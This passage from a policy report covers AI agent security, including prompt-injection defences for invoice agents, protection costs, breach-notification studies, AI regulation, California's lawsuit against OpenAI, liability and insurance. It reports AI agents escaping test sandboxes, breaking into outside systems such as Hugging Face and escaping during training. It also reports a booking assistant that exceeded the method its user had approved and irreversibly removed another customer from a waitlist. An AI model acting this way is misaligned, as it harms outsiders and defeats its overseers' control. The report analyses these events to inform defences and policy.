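Least privilege is the most effective defence against this attack because the agent cannot change bank details, even if the model follows the hidden text. The guidance also recommends filters for injected instructions and a second agent to check new tasks, but both depend on a model recognising the attack, and adaptive attackers have often evaded such checks.

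The company should also check the agent's permissions each time it acts. In another scenario from the guidance, a customer-service agent relies on permissions granted when it started up, so an attacker who later takes over one of its components can still use them.

Identity systems are less developed for AI agents than for employees. Giving an invoice agent its own identity lets a company cut off the agent without locking out the clerk whose login it would otherwise have used. NIST has launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes a paper on how agents should identify themselves and what they should be allowed to do. The law firm Pillsbury says the work may lead to a demonstration with existing identity standards, and that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence regulators and buyers.

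Human approval takes a lot of time if people check carefully. Checking 200 invoices a day at two minutes each would take almost seven hours, and the company would save little by having an agent. Checking only large or unusual payments would take 20 minutes if there were ten a day. The approver should see the original invoice, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's version. The guidance adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

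Irreversible actions deserve the most attention, even when the stakes seem low. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved that method, and no attacker was involved.

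In their guidance, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices without supervision seems to fall outside that limit. The company could have the agent prepare payments for a person to release, or use ordinary software to match invoices with orders. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives that may carry less risk than an agent.

The recommendations cover dozens of practices but don't include estimates of how much each one reduces the danger, so a small business can't tell where to begin. Restricting what an AI agent can access is probably the best start, since it requires no expertise in AI and protects against mistakes as well as attacks.

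### What it would cost

Published figures on the cost of protection are scarce, and they measure different things.

| Layer | Nearest published figure | What the figure covers | Credible price for adequate protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Tens of billions of dollars, according to Nevo | Building full-scale SL5 facilities | Only a rough one for SL5, and none for SL3 or SL4 |
| Test environments | None | – | None |
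| Deployed agents | 2.8 times as many tokens | The extra use of a model by CaMeL in one set of tests | None |
| Shared software | $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash from Anthropic | A pledge, not an estimate of need | None |
| Old devices | About $55 | The purchase price of an off-brand TV box | None |

Adding these figures would combine a construction budget, computing use, a gift of credits and a shop price. The total would mean nothing.

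Nevo's figure is the closest to a real estimate, but he doesn't break it down or say how much of it is for security and how much is for an ordinary data centre. He also proposes that the government own the facilities, so the figure isn't what one developer would have to pay.

The lack of a price estimate for test environments is surprising after the incidents of 2026. Much of the cost probably comes from the time researchers lose waiting for someone to approve a connection or check a piece of software. Developers could measure this, but they have little reason to publish the result.

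A company can estimate the cost of some security measures for its own agents. If an employee paid $40 an hour spends twenty minutes each working day approving an agent's actions, that costs about $3,300 a year. The company can compare that with the fraud it expects the checks to prevent. It can't make the same calculation for old devices elsewhere on the internet, because they belong to other people.

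### What it would mean to trust a deployment

The claim that an AI system is "secure" is too vague to test. A company that wants others to trust its system should state which attacker the system is meant to withstand, how much loss the company would accept, which independent tests the system has passed, and under what conditions the company would withdraw it.

For the invoice agent, the attacker might be a criminal who can send e-mail and knows the suppliers' names but has no staff login. The company could have its bank limit payments that no human has approved to a total of $5,000 a day. If someone reviews the records every three days, the company can lose at most $15,000 in unapproved payments between reviews. It could lose more if the approver makes mistakes.

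The testers should be free to adapt their attacks, and their fee shouldn't depend on a good result. The company should withdraw the agent if it finds an unexplained payment, if the records stop, or if the supplier changes the underlying model before anyone has tested the new one. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to have ways of interrupting or halting an agent. Somebody must also have the authority to use them, and a lack of that authority was part of the problem at OpenAI.

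Testing works fairly well at this scale. If 1,000 independent attacks of one kind all fail, their true success rate is probably below 0.3% (95% confidence). This doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried, and the joint guidance warns that gaps in current evaluations make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". Still, the company can repeat the tests and will eventually notice most missing money.

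The same criteria are much harder to apply to model weights. A developer can't accept a small loss, because a thief needs only one copy, and withdrawing the model after a theft doesn't recover that copy. The condition for withdrawal has to be an earlier event, such as a failed security exercise or an unexplained transfer of data.

Nevo suggests quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and deception. These would be far more demanding than commercial tests. But even if a developer withstood 20 of them over five years, that record would be compatible with an attacker success rate of up to 14% per attempt, assuming the attempts were independent and equally difficult. A rival state might also spend years on a single operation, use methods the American agencies don't know, or bribe someone the agencies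 wouldn't.

Real attacks provide little evidence of how well defences work. National security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about, and most such intrusions go undiscovered for years. A developer that has detected no theft may have good defences or may have missed one. Because evidence is limited, RAND's feasibility scores are a rough average of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. If a developer announces that it has reached SL5, outsiders will have to rely largely on its assessors' judgement, so they should ask whether the assessors work for the developer.

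## Evidence on laws, liability, insurance and public funding

A developer that protects its model weights from foreign states pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to others. A government that wants more protection than the developer would buy can require it, make the developer pay for damage when protection fails, rely on insurers to reward careful firms, or spend public money. Researchers know most about a milder policy that only requires firms to tell people about a breach.

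### What breach-notification laws changed

California passed the first data breach notification law in 2002, and every US state had one by 2018. These laws could reduce harm in two ways. People who learn that a thief has their details can freeze their credit or cancel a card. Firms may also invest in security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of notifying people. Only the second effect would reduce underinvestment.

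*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. States adopted the laws at different times, so the study compared changes in reported identity theft between 2002 and 2009 in states with and without one. Sullivan and Maniff's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) describes the same result as a fall in identity theft overall, which would be a much larger effect. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so a 6.1% cut in those thefts would reduce the total by at most about 2%.

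Later studies disagree about whether breach notification laws work. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of stolen data. Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out that breach counts are a poor test because the laws also make more breaches public, but that doesn't explain why misuse didn't fall. Other researchers using a similar method found fewer breaches, and found that firms covered by the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise.

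Differences between the laws may explain some of the disagreement. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state that adopted a provision with a mix of other states, weighted to resemble it before the change.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Firms must notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| The law also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
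| Firms must notify the people affected | 3–5% fewer |
| Victims can sue | 3–5% fewer |
| Firms must report even breaches they consider low-risk | About 5% more |

The last result may mean that people ignore notices when they get too many. But the data are reports of identity theft, and a notice can prompt someone to check an account and report a theft they would otherwise have missed. That would make any notification law look less effective than it is.

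Kesari concludes that the laws work mainly by helping people protect themselves, and that trying to punish firms through their reputations may backfire. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tests whether customers punish firms at all, using the 2014 theft of 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. If customers were punishing the firm, sales should have fallen most where they could easily shop elsewhere, so the researchers compared 188 stores that had a competing Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, and found no significant difference.

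The result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on sales, calculated from the standard errors, runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise but is still consistent with a fall of up to 5%, which a retailer would notice.

Notification has a weakness with AI agents, because a firm can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice theirs. *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* recommends making disclosure part of broader security regulation. For AI, that regulation could include a duty to search for incidents.

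### Rules in force in December 2026

The European Union and California have adopted binding rules that cover parts of the problem, while the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The table describes the EU and California laws as originally adopted.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Security duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
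| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights; report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
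| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, and developers that volunteer | Agencies must strengthen their defences; developers may offer early access to models | None for developers |

The Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, but its requirements for secure design and security updates don't apply until December 2027. It largely exempts volunteers who maintain free software without a commercial purpose. This spares them costs they couldn't bear, but it doesn't solve the shortage of maintainers' time.

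The AI Act doesn't define "adequate". A developer might consider SL2 adequate for a model that the European Commission thinks needs SL4. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers are expected to name the attackers they defend against, including criminals and insiders, which roughly corresponds to SL3. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is €600 million, so even a one-in-ten chance of that fine is worth spending up to €60 million to avoid.

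California's AI law defines reportable incidents narrowly. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither.

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate their searches for flaws, check what they find and decide which patches are most urgent. This could reduce the duplicate reports that took up maintainers' time in Project Glasswing. But participation is voluntary, and the order gives the clearinghouse no power to make anyone install a patch.

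Under the order, developers may also give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Industry argued that the longer period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

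Researchers have measured the effect of breach notification laws, but these AI rules are too new for that. A mandatory standard is most likely to work where a regulator can name a precaution, such as keeping a payment agent from editing bank details, and check that a firm has taken it. Requiring a score on a fixed test is riskier. Some of the defences that adaptive attackers later beat more than 90% of the time could have met a requirement to stop 99% of known prompt injections.

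### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Other states had already begun to act over the Hugging Face attack. Fifteen had demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama had issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

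The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety precautions and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

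Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these were cases in which OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint says OpenAI had made only 27 of them public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It also alleges that an agent escaped during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and that the training run continued for two hours even though OpenAI noticed the escape within minutes. If this is true, OpenAI again detected a problem but was slow to act on it.

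OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over something every major AI developer had found. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI's precautions, because the other developers could also have been careless.

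The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled. Otherwise, the court order and the loss of profits would matter much more than the penalties.

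The nuisance claim may be hard to prove because the known damage fell mostly on a few organisations, while the state relies heavily on the danger to everyone else. As of November, no court had ruled on either claim.

### Liability for developers and users

Liability makes a firm count other people's losses as its own. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, a firm that had to compensate outsiders for their $30 million loss would raise its security spending from $1 million to $3 million, the best amount for the firm and outsiders combined.

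Liability works less well if victims can't identify who harmed them. If they could trace only one breach in three to the firm, it would spend about $1.8 million on security. A firm also can't pay more than it has. If it would go bankrupt after losing $15 million, it would spend only about $1.4 million, because it wouldn't pay for any further damage. Both limits matter for AI because small companies can run agents that do a lot of damage, and an attack through stolen accounts may be hard to trace.

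The evidence from breach notification is only mildly encouraging, because a right to sue had a small effect in Kesari's study. People often struggle to prove that a particular breach harmed them, or how much it cost them. A company whose AI agent paid a criminal would have less trouble proving its loss, because it knows how much money is missing.

The case for holding developers liable is that they train the model, can test it against attacks and can repair it for all their customers at once. A customer can't fix a model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's e-mail, and no customer may be involved when a developer's own agents escape from a test.

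The case for holding the company that deploys an agent liable is that the company decides what the agent can access. If it lets an invoice agent change suppliers' bank details and someone uses that access to commit fraud, the company could have prevented the loss more cheaply than the developer. Making developers pay for every loss of this kind would also give their customers less reason to be careful. A sensible compromise is to divide the loss according to which precautions each side neglected, although courts would need good records of what the agent did and what it could access.

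Open-weight models are harder to fit into this scheme because their developers can't withdraw them or see how people use them. Strict liability for every misuse might stop developers from releasing open models, which defenders also use. Hugging Face's investigators needed an open model when commercial models refused to analyse the attack.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim against developers for certain kinds of harm without proving negligence. It protects only individuals, so a company whose AI agent pays a false invoice would have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

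A safe harbour protects a firm from some legal claims if it follows a recognised standard. In 2018, Ohio gave companies a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if their security programme followed an established framework, such as NIST's. A small firm then knows what to do and has a reason to do it. But firms may stop at the standard even when they know it is inadequate. This is a bigger problem for AI agents than for ordinary databases, because standards for agents are still being developed and attacks on them change quickly. A safe harbour that expired after a year or two would limit the damage from a bad standard.

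### Insurance and shared failures

An insurer can improve security by charging careful firms less or refusing to cover careless ones. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020 and 2021, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication. This is good evidence that insurers can get firms to adopt a specific precaution, but it is harder to tell how many breaches the requirement prevented, because firms that buy insurance may already be more careful than those that don't.

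Insurance also does little about harm to outsiders unless the insured firm is liable for it. If the firm owes its customers nothing after a breach, its insurer has no financial reason to prevent their losses. Insurance can therefore strengthen liability but is a poor substitute for it.

AI creates a further problem for insurers because many firms use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million a year on average and rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 firms run the same agent and one attack works on all of them, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer needs much larger reserves, and it will either raise premiums to cover them or exclude the risk.

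After the NotPetya attack, insurers excluded more losses from their policies. Merck's insurers refused to cover its losses, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. The same year, the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. In 2026, American insurers gained access to standard wording for excluding harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. Specialist policies may fill some of the gap, but a firm's existing insurance may not cover harm caused by its AI agents.

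An insurance exclusion can help security, because a firm that must bear a loss itself has more reason to prevent it. But it also removes the insurer's inspections and price signals where they would help a small business most.

### What public money would buy

Public money makes the most sense for work that benefits many people but isn't worth the price to any one of them. In the earlier example of ten companies that share a software library, one company would pay for the first audit anyway. A government that paid for the second and third audits would spend $120,000 to save the companies $400,000. If it paid for the first audit instead, it would only save one company the expense, and the library would be no safer.

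DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used public money to produce tools that others can use, but it isn't evidence that subsidies for ordinary security budgets work.

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations published an open letter, "A call for collective action on cyber defense". The signatories included OpenAI and Google (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*), as well as Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. They ask governments to share intelligence and provide funding, and AI developers to offer "significant funding, training, and hands-on support" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*). CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* adds that much of this help is for under-resourced operators of critical infrastructure.

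The letter doesn't name any sums. The table compares it with other proposals, including OpenAI's private pledge.

| Proposal | Sum | Purpose | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | None given | Coordinated defence and help for infrastructure operators | Governments and AI developers |
| Executive Order 14409 | No new money; officials look for available grant funds | AI tools that detect flaws | US taxpayers |
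| Nevo's SL5 facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | Protecting model weights from states | US government |
| OpenAI's Daybreak pledge | $1 billion in credits | AI tools for defenders with small budgets | OpenAI |

The executive order's grants would pay for finding flaws, although fixing them and installing the patches now take longer. Paying maintainers or helping a water company install patches might prevent more harm than funding another detection tool. Nevo's facilities would cost far more, but they would protect against a danger that developers have little commercial reason to spend money on.

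The open letter also says that defenders need AI-powered tools. Several signatories sell such tools, so they have the same conflict of interest as AI companies that run their own defence programmes. A levy on AI developers could fund independent engineers instead. Those who profit from capable models would then pay more of the cost, but a levy in one country wouldn't reach a foreign company that publishes open weights.

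Grants can also fail for lack of skilled workers. In 2021, Congress approved $1 billion over four years to improve cybersecurity in state and local governments, or about $5 million per state per year if spread evenly. That can pay for useful work, but a small town may still have trouble finding an engineer to do it.

### Large firms and paperwork

The strongest objection to security rules is that large firms can comply more easily than small ones. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion and 20% for one that takes in $10 million. The small company may leave the market or sell itself to the large one. Customers would then depend on fewer suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product could affect more customers.

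California's revenue threshold spares small developers its heaviest duties, but a developer's revenue doesn't determine how much harm an attacker could do with its stolen weights. It would be better to base security duties on what a model can do and use revenue only to decide who gets financial help. The executive order could favour established firms because it has officials and developers jointly choose who gets early access to the best models. They could easily choose a large bank and overlook the volunteer who maintains a software library the bank depends on.

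Rules can also reward firms for writing documents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which gives them a legal reason to promise little. Reporting duties can also produce thousands of trivial reports, and a regulator may then miss a serious one. Kesari's finding about low-risk breaches suggests that more reporting isn't always better.

A regulator could avoid some of this by checking results. It could send independent testers to attack a firm's agents without warning, or inspect a sample of test environments for open internet connections. These checks cost more than reading a framework and need skilled staff, whom governments also struggle to hire. But they would have been more likely than a published policy to reveal the open connections in Anthropic's tests.
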